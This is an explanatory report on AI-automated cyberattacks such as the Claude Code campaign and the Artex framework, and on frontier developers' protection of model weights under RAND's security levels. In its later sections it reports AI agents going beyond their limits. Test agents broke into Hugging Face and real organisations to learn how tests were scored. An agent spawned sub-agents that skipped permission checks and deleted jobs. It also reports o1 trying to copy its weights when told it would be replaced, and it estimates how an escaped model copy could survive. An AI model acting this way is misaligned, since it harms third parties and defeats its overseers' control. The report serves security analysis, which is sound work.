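In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that 80 to 90 percent of the work was automated and that as many as four intrusions succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. People reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the removal of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*.

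BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Claude made mistakes, including inventing passwords. An attacker who couldn't tell real passwords from invented ones would have wasted time, so some human skill still helped.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible for the hacking campaign. China's embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed Anthropic's claim when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic didn't explain how it had detected the campaign or identified the group, according to *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection of analyses from ASPI, an Australian think tank. The Congressional Research Service says some researchers doubt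 the campaign was as successful or autonomous as Anthropic claimed.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which also sells AI for defence. Its basic account is still probably right, because the company had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product helped spies.

If the attribution is also right, the hackers belonged to a group that could have attacked these targets without AI, and AI gave them extra labour. Anthropic went further, saying that small groups might soon carry out attacks that once required a state's capabilities. In a later analysis that gives this some support, Anthropic found that the campaign used about as many techniques as attackers it rates as medium-risk, and stood out because an AI agent coordinated those techniques. A less skilled group could copy that approach once somebody had built the software for it.

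### Artex

In July 2026 a GitHub user called Autumn-27 released Artex, a free tool for testing a network's security. It relies on outside AI models such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT, gives them hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. Autumn-27 withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

The FBI warned on 13 November that the AI hacking tool Artex let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It had found that attackers mostly ran Artex on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. So they were already doing considerable damage without a frontier model. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX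 Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The gang allegedly stole about 8.2 million records.

In one of the most detailed accounts of an espionage campaign that used the tool, CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, had targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. It confirmed what the hackers did after getting in at only nine of them. CrowdStrike also told a reporter that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure is less certain because it includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence.

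A person instructed the agents throughout the campaign. A Google analyst said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Many attempts with the tool also fail. Microsoft attributed an attack on the IT company ConnectWise to a different China-aligned group but said most of that group's targeting was unsuccessful, according to *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026).

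On 4 December the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind recent breaches at several US agencies. Officials told the paper they were quite confident about one target, an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information. Officials and outside experts also thought China-linked hackers had probably used Artex, an AI tool, to breach the FBI's National Crime Information Center, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

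Much of this is unverified. The Times linked Artex to breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The New York Post said the hackers had also used it against the CIA system. In its alert, the FBI did not mention these breaches or blame China for them. Nobody has said publicly how serious they were. China denies involvement and accuses its critics of spreading disinformation for political purposes, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

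Firmer evidence comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving Artex and similar tools, some of them at federal agencies. It didn't name the agencies or say how many incidents there were, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA also said that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Artex floods targets with attempts to exploit known, unfixed flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. A breach of an old government system therefore doesn't show that Artex could get through a frontier developer's defences.

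### What happens to a scale based on people and money

AI makes team size a much worse guide to an attacker's strength than it was when RAND published its scale in 2024. CrowdStrike said a hacker working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, but it had seen more than 1,500 an hour with Artex. Measured by commands sent, one operator does the work of about 38 people, nearly four times the size of RAND's crime syndicate team (OC3). Many of the commands are probably useless, but they cost the attacker very little.

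AI also makes an attacker's budget a worse guide to what they can do. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI reported in July, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. RAND's amateur attacker (OC1), with $1,000 to spend, could cover that cost for about 60 such intrusions using the cheaper model. These figures exclude the other agents' work.

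The tests suggest a smaller change in skill. The Last Ones, a test attack, takes a person 20 hours, or half a week's work, and RAND's lone professional (OC2) has several weeks. A model that can complete the attack might therefore give an amateur roughly the skill of a lone professional, at least against a weakly defended network, but it wouldn't give them the skill of a state.

Ten people working for three months put in roughly 5,000 hours, which is about 250 times as long as the simulated attack, or eight doublings. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they would reach 5,000-hour tasks in about three years. If it doubles every 8 months, they would take a little over five. RAND's standard state operation (OC4), with 100 people working for a year, involves about 200,000 hours of work, and models would reach tasks of that length in five to nine years. AI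 could replace a team's labour much sooner than this, because agents can divide the work among themselves as people do. The trends may also slow down, which would lengthen these estimates.

AI can give an attacker more labour, but it can't provide a state's legal cover, wiretaps or long-standing access. An amateur with a good model might now search for software flaws as well as a crime syndicate does, but still have no way to bribe an engineer. Rating each attacker separately on hacking, recruiting insiders and physical entry would therefore be more useful than giving it a single overall score.

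AI also helps strong attackers. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that Vapor Panda was already a sophisticated group and that AI allowed it to attack hundreds of organisations at once (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). In June 2026, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee that a suspected China-linked actor had used AI agents to map and probe Asian technology companies. If a shortage of skilled people limited how many OC4 operations a leading state could run when RAND made its estimates, it could probably run more now.

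Companies that work with an AI developer may also become easier targets. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to focus on valuable targets, while AI agents can examine everyone's forgotten websites and old code. An intruder could therefore get into a developer's network through a small supplier that nobody used to bother attacking.

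### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. A frontier developer is better placed to do this than almost anyone, because it can search its systems with its best model months before outsiders have one as good. The FBI also plans to use AI agents for defence under its September 2026 cyber strategy, according to CyberScoop.

Today's attack tools also leave traces that defenders can detect. According to Help Net Security, Ireland's cybersecurity centre has advised that AI agents that operate quickly rather than stealthily will probably touch honeypots, fake systems set up to catch intruders. Meyers said that companies that can see clearly what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock could still detect such attacks.

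Defenders have difficulty reacting in time. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while a decision to shut down an important system may take an hour. Copying the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example takes less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so a company that waits for a manager's approval could detect the thief and still fail to stop the copying. Finding flaws quickly doesn't help much either if engineers need weeks to repair them safely.

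AI helps attackers less when they target employees or enter buildings. It can write convincing messages to employees, and North Korea's IT workers already use it to get through job interviews under false identities. But it can't supply a million-dollar bribe or carry a storage device out of a data centre. If AI helps a well-run company fix software flaws faster than attackers can find them, bribery and physical entry will make up more of the remaining risk.

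### Agents that attacked on their own

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which was not a target of the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

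On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the first in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

No public account of these incidents reports a theft of frontier weights, but the agents did serious damage without trying to steal a model or escape from their developers. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test works might also copy a weights file if that helped with its task.

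### Why a developer might suspect its own models

Developers use AI agents to write code, run experiments and manage computers, so the agents have some of the same access as employees. An agent can also work all night, and the threat of prison can't deter it. An outsider might trick an agent into sending out files, just as an employee might be tricked into opening a malicious attachment.

The number of agents also matters. If each of one million tasks a year carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of an attempted theft, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63 percent. But copies of a model are less independent than employees because they share the same weights, so a situation that leads one to misbehave may lead hundreds to do the same, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face. A developer does have some advantages over an ordinary employer. It can test a model thousands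 of times before giving it access, record everything it does and take it out of service.

A model doesn't automatically have access to its own weights. They are in the memory of the servers that compute its answers, while the commands it issues as an agent normally run on other machines. To copy itself, the model would have to gain access to those servers or to a stored copy of the weights, move terabytes of data elsewhere, start itself on new hardware and keep that hardware running.

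AISI tested many of these abilities separately in RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates in its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though it thought models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Today's models are much better at hacking, so those results probably understate what current models can do.

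An AI model might itself try to copy its own weights. In December 2024 Apollo Research gave several models a strong instruction to pursue a goal, then let them discover that their developer planned to replace them. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy what it took to be its own weights in about 2 percent of runs. Because the file was fake and the situation was contrived, the result shows that such behaviour is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

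A model that copied itself out would need as much hardware as one stolen by a person, which is 16 accelerators for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. It would have to earn or steal the money to rent them, or run on somebody else's servers without permission, as criminals already do. If the owner of those servers had a 5 percent chance each day of finding it and shutting it down, a single copy would have about a 21 percent chance of lasting a month. With three copies on unrelated servers, the chance that at least one lasted a month would be about 52 percent, but the model would need 48 accelerators. A smaller model could hide more easily, but it would probably be less able to escape.

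## Which attackers can AI companies keep out today?

The leading AI companies can probably keep out most criminals, but they can't count on stopping a capable state that targets them or an employee who already works with the weights. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, and Anthropic has publicly said much the same about itself. Outsiders have few ways to check, because the companies publish almost nothing about how their defences perform in tests.

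### RAND's five levels of defence

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop, using the same categories as its scale of attacking operations.

| Level | Attackers | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Likely stop their attempts |
| SL2 | Lone professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Likely stop most of them |
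| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Likely stop them |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers running standard operations (OC4) | Likely stop most of these operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states running top-priority operations (OC5) | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations |

The definitions of the highest security levels are worded more cautiously. A company at SL4 would probably stop most of a leading state's routine operations, while at SL5 it only has to be plausible to claim that the company would stop most top-priority ones. That caution reflects the experts' disagreement about OC5 operations and the limits of the technology. RAND said in 2024 that some of the measures it recommended against the most capable states weren't yet feasible.

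A company could reasonably say that it would "likely" stop a crime syndicate whether its chance of doing so was 80 percent or 95 percent, but the difference matters when several syndicates try. Suppose that five make a serious attempt in a year and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent if the company stops 80 percent of such attempts, and about 23 percent if it stops 95 percent.

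A company's level also depends on its least protected copy of a model. Anthropic runs government versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. But the model those versions are based on also runs in ordinary commercial clouds, and a thief would try there first.

RAND meant the levels as guidelines and said nobody should treat them as part of a compliance regime. No official inspector therefore awards them, and two assessors could rate the same company differently.

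### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times based its ratings on information from two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions. The ratings describe how well the companies could resist an attack. They don't show that anyone has stolen a model, as newmoney's Greek summary of the story, *Financial Times*, points out.

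Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers far below what it takes to withstand China. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. Neuberger said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments, but it doesn't seem to have disputed the rating.

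Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. That position gives Rosen some reason to stress the companies' weaknesses. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post that discusses security lapses in April 2026, had already placed frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic, which would prefer to look secure, describes its own limits in similar terms, so the rating is probably about right for Anthropic. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner because it rests mainly on Rosen and the two anonymous sources.

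The same week the story came out, the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although the risk wasn't immediate or widespread. US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, Gupta reports. This could give states a new reason to steal a model, because a foreign intelligence service with that ability could in theory read a great deal of secret Western communication, including messages it had intercepted and stored years earlier.

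### What SL3 would mean for each attacker

Several accounts of the Financial Times report say that the companies can stop criminals but not states. That is a fair description of a company at SL3, but it overstates the defenses of one that hasn't fully reached that level. Such a company should still stop opportunists and most gangs, but it can't be confident of stopping the most capable crime syndicates, such as one with several zero-days and a bribed employee.

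SL3 is also supposed to cover insiders, and the companies may fall short there. Anthropic explicitly doesn't promise to stop theft by employees who have access to the systems that handle weights. If RAND meant SL3 to cover those employees, Anthropic doesn't claim to meet SL3 in full.

Whether a company can keep out a state depends more on how much effort the state makes than on the company's security level. An SL3 company should withstand a broad campaign like Vapor Panda's, because Artex mostly tries known flaws, but probably not a team that spent a year on that company alone. Even then, the state might make a mistake or decide that the weights aren't worth the trouble, and an SL3 company is partly relying on the state to decide that.

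### Who Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic gives the most detailed public account of which thieves it is trying to stop. It protects its more capable models with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which guard against both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures' first use, with Claude Opus 4. A model triggers them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

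In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 should protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded three kinds of attacker:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, which can build new attacks from zero-days
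- "sophisticated insiders"

The last exclusion is much broader than it sounds. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition does not require any skill, so a junior engineer with no hacking experience would count if their job let them request an hour's access. It may also cover people outside Anthropic. The company sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of their staff presumably maintain the machines involved.

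Anthropic lists ten security controls suited to the attackers it says it can stop. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A second employee must approve access to the weights, which should stop a lone thief who has stolen one person's account. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also rejects sensitive commands from outside approved networks, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer. A state has more ways around these controls. It could recruit both employees whose approval it needs, or find an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the limits.

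Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of that report, says that the scope was essentially unchanged and still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently keep these attackers out. It can't easily know this about its competitors, but a company has little reason to say it about itself unless it is true.

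Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security, which gives attackers more places to attack. As it tightens customer checks and defences against distillation, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

### How the exclusions changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) required ASL-3 security to withstand attacks by the company's own employees, but not by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state or by states that specifically targeted the company.

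On 14 May 2025, Anthropic replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which introduced the definition based on access. The earlier version had covered an employee who worked with the weights and decided to copy them, but the new one didn't. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The change may have had a good reason, since it is very hard to stop people from misusing access they need for their work. But narrowing a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard less informative.

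In February 2026, Anthropic hardly changed its list of excluded attackers, but it made a big change to what it promised for later models. Under the 2025 policies, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required ASL-4, a higher level of security intended to stop theft by states. Anthropic was therefore supposed to stop excluding states once its models became capable enough.

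Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, turns that requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace or dramatically accelerate large research teams, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It says it can't commit to this unconditionally on its own, because if one careful developer stops to improve its security while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

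The argument has some force, because a rival with weaker security could lose an equally dangerous model. But it works less well for theft than for most other risks. If Anthropic's model is the best in the world, keeping it from a thief helps regardless of what other companies do. In practice, the policy now doesn't require Anthropic to be able to stop a state by any particular point.

The recommendation on insiders is even further from current practice. Anthropic thinks developers of models that can automate research should be able to withstand malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Its own ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop an engineer who can request temporary access.

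Anthropic's schedule makes the gap more serious. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but doesn't say that these would bring it to SL4. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but it hadn't concentrated on physical security to match. If its systems do reach that level in early 2027, Anthropic could have a model that it thinks the industry should protect from states before it has finished these improvements.

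### What the other developers say

The other leading developers say less about which attackers they expect to stop. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic did so five times between February and July 2026), so the comparison below uses versions dated 2025 for the other developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High requires stronger security controls. If a model is becoming Critical, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework describes controls such as access management and monitoring but doesn't list the attackers they should stop.

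Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's levels to recommend roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. SL2 is surprisingly low for a model that could help somebody cause mass casualties, because a crime syndicate or an insider could probably defeat it. Google presents these as minimum levels for the whole field, so its own security may be better.

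In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to protect models that reach its High or Critical thresholds against hacking and exfiltration. For Critical models, it promises this only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

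| Company | Attackers it says it defends against | Attackers it excludes | What triggers stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Criminals, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights | States that target it, about ten groups with similar resources, insiders with access to weights | Serious help for novices with chemical or biological weapons |
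| OpenAI (April 2025) | No list of attackers | None named | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Implied by the RAND level: lone professionals at SL2, gangs and insiders at SL3, most state operations at SL4 | None named, but SL2 and SL3 wouldn't reliably stop states | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks (SL2), faster AI research (SL3), automated AI research (SL4) |
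| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers in general | None named | Serious help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | None; one standard for all critical model information |

A company that doesn't name any attackers its security claims exclude isn't necessarily better protected. OpenAI names none, but the Financial Times gave it the same rating as Anthropic. Anthropic's stated exclusions let critics point to particular gaps, while a general promise of strong security is almost impossible to disprove.

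The companies chose their triggers mainly by how much harm a model could do, which isn't the same as how much somebody would want to steal it. For example, hacking is probably the ability that states most want from a stolen model, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, though the policies of OpenAI, Google and Meta do.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. The public product, Fable 5, has the same weights but broader filters that block dangerous requests. These measures work on customers, but a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the filters.

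### How much can outsiders check?

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies' own assessments. The companies have good reason to leave out details, because a precise description of a weakness would help an attacker, but the omissions can make the rest of an assessment hard to judge. Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten controls from the public version of its August report without identifying the six. Readers therefore know that Anthropic limits the data leaving its sensitive systems, but not whether that limit has an important exception.

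Ordinary security certificates help only a little. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Auditors who use these standards check whether a company has sensible controls and follows its own procedures, but they don't try to steal a model the way an intelligence service would.

An independent review of Anthropic's reasoning would tell outsiders more. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of its risk reports. The trust hadn't requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic has also committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and it planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access. It is not yet clear whether these evaluators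 would examine protection against theft or mainly model behaviour.

A recent failure at Anthropic shows why an outside view matters. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had this access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the report as saying that many of the firms that supplied them couldn't have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for the less advanced of its two categories of chemical and biological threat. The failure didn't expose weights, but anyone who had asked Anthropic during those months would probably have heard that the filters were working.

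In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could access the models for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no access to weights. Detection was again slower than the response, and two weeks could be long enough for a thief to copy all of a model's weights.

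Another incident affected machines closer to the weights. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed the incident only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm that, because nobody was monitoring the agents and there is no record. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this.

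The most direct way to test a defence is to hire people to attack it, which is called red-teaming. Over three weeks in February and March 2026, a METR staff member attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The exercise shows that a single outsider can find weaknesses the company has missed, but it tested only the monitoring of agents, not the other defences an attacker would have to get past to steal the weights.

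A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists and can show that a company is below SL3, but failed attacks can't show that a company has reached SL4. Suppose that three equally skilled teams independently try to reach the weights and all fail. If each had a 63 percent chance of success, all three would still fail about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the result can't rule out a success rate that high. Ten failures would lower the limit to about 26 percent, but few companies would pay for ten full attempts. Red teams also have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail engineers or threaten their relatives, and they don't have a state's secret stock of zero-days.

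Governments could run more realistic tests, because their intelligence agencies know methods that private teams don't. They would probably keep the results secret, so the company would learn much more than the public. Assessors could still publish some useful facts without helping an attacker, such as the date of the test, which systems they tested, which category of attacker they imitated and whether they reached the weights. Outsiders who have only a leaked rating can't tell whether "just below SL3" means a few unfinished tasks or an open route to the weights.

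## Which attackers should be defended against first?

AI companies should start with measures that hinder almost any thief, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Whether they should then spend heavily on defending against states depends on how much harm a state could do with a stolen model and how much the spending would reduce the chance of a state getting one. Experts disagree about both. But some defences against states take years to build, so a company that waits for experts to agree may start too late.

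### From a threat model to a budget

A threat model describes which attackers a system must withstand, what they want and what they can do. To turn it into a budget, a company can estimate how many attempts each attacker will make in a year, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful one would do. Multiplying the three gives the expected annual loss from that attacker. The figures in this example are invented, and one unit of harm stands for $10 million.

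| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per theft | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 50 | 1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A state | 1 | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The criminals make 50 times as many attempts as the state, but the state accounts for 98 percent of the expected loss. That share depends heavily on the harm estimate. If a state could do only 1 unit of harm with the model, perhaps because a free model would soon be just as good, its expected loss would fall to 0.3 and the criminals would rank first. The two expected losses are equal when a state theft does about 1.7 units of harm.

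The estimate for criminals could also be too low. Suppose that one criminal theft in ten ends with the weights online, where every hostile government and terrorist group can download them, and that each such leak does 100 units of harm. The average criminal theft then does 10.9 units of harm, and the expected loss from criminals rises from 0.5 to 5.45.

The attacker responsible for the largest loss isn't always the best one to defend against first. Suppose that spending $2 million would halve the criminals' chance of success, saving 0.25 units, or $2.5 million a year. If the same money cut the state's chance only from 30 to 29.9 percent, it would save $1 million, so the company should defend against the criminals first. If it cut the state's chance to 29 percent, it would save $10 million, and the company should defend against the state first. Nobody can estimate a state's chances that precisely,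 so this method is more useful for showing what the ranking depends on than for settling it.

Comparing small sums can also mislead, because defences against states often work only in combination. Isolating a network achieves little if a spy can carry a drive out of the building. The first $2 million might make no difference, while $100 million might cut the state's chance of success from 30 to 10 percent and save $200 million a year. A company that always spent its next $2 million where it did the most good would never build the full set of defences.

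The ranking also depends on whose losses count. If a state used a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that bore 1 percent of that harm would have an expected loss of 0.3 from the state, and could sensibly put criminals first even though the public would want it to put the state first. This is a good argument for government rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven sets of security rules in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that the bodies behind those rules acted because they thought market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

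### The measures to take first

In 2024 RAND named seven measures that frontier developers should prioritise. None was in wide use at the time, and RAND thought all were feasible within a year. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it hinders most | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Keeps the weights on a few monitored systems | Anyone looking for a forgotten copy | Attacking one of the remaining systems |
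| Fewer people with access | Reduces the number of accounts and employees that can reach the weights | Insiders, recruiters, hackers with stolen logins | Recruiting one of the few |
| Hardened interfaces | Lets staff use the model without being able to copy it | Insiders and hackers posing as them | Finding a flaw in the interface |
| Insider programme | Trains staff, watches for misuse and gives people a way to report pressure | Employees, and the gangs or states that recruit them | Using a patient, well-trained spy |
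| Outside testing | Pays skilled outsiders to attempt a theft | Hackers of most kinds | Using methods the testers don't know or can't legally use |
| Layered defences | Puts further barriers behind the first | Gangs and states with a zero-day | Gaining control of all the layers at once |
| Confidential computing | Keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs | Cloud staff, and intruders who control a server | Breaking the chip's protection |

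A company should first track down its copies of the weights and reduce their number, because it can't guard a copy it has lost track of. Suppose each copy independently has a 2 percent chance of being left exposed in a given year. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 33 percent with 20 copies and about 8 percent with four. RAND also regards centralising the copies as a prerequisite for many other controls.

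RAND's experts agreed less about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, but others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A hardened interface makes the choice easier. Researchers mostly need to query a model or train it further, and the interface can let them do both without offering a command that copies the weights. RAND advises keeping this software simple and using as little outside code as possible, so that it has fewer flaws for attackers to find.

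Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or moving, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. With confidential computing, the weights are readable only inside a protected part of the hardware, and the company releases the key only after verifying that the hardware is running approved software. This helps against people who control the machine but shouldn't have the model, such as a cloud provider's technicians. It won't stop an employee if the approved software lets them export the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step, but RAND described it as not ready for production use in mid-2024, so a one-year timeline may have been optimistic.

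RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past two is 9 percent, past four about 0.8 percent and past eight less than 0.01 percent. But if one administrator controls all eight layers, an attacker who bribes that administrator gets past all of them at once. A company should therefore give different people control of different layers before paying for more layers.

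Keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hardening interfaces probably offer the best value whatever the threat model, because every thief has to reach the file and get it out. An insider programme is nearly as safe an investment, because RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Outside testing is also worth buying early, provided the testers can see the system's design and code and try a theft with an employee's access, as RAND recommends from SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly say that frontier developers can probably begin on the first three levels of protection for research insights now, whatever their threat model.

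Companies have adopted some of these ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that in 2025 OpenAI began keeping internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection. It also let employees work only on projects they had clearance for. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to a particular incident.

### What only a state-level threat justifies

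Some defences are worth their cost only if a company expects a capable state to attack. RAND's experts gave criminals little chance of using side channels or placing a spy on the staff, so a company worried only about criminals would gain little from shielding its buildings or vetting staff as strictly as an intelligence agency does.

At SL5, the weights of any model not in commercial use stay on a network with no outside connection. Even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room, and engineers can't plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault. Customers need access to a model on sale, so isolation mainly protects models still in training or reserved for internal use, which are the most attractive to thieves. For models on sale, RAND recommends developing sealed devices that would answer requests without ever releasing the weights stored inside, much as banks use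 special hardware to protect encryption keys.

**Verified supply chains.** RAND's SL4 benchmark requires auditing the code in all the hardware in staff devices. SL5 allows only hardware and software that the company made itself or got from an extremely reliable source, and few AI companies could make their own chips. Arnold reports that developers sometimes have no alternative to Chinese parts, because China dominates the hardware supply chain.

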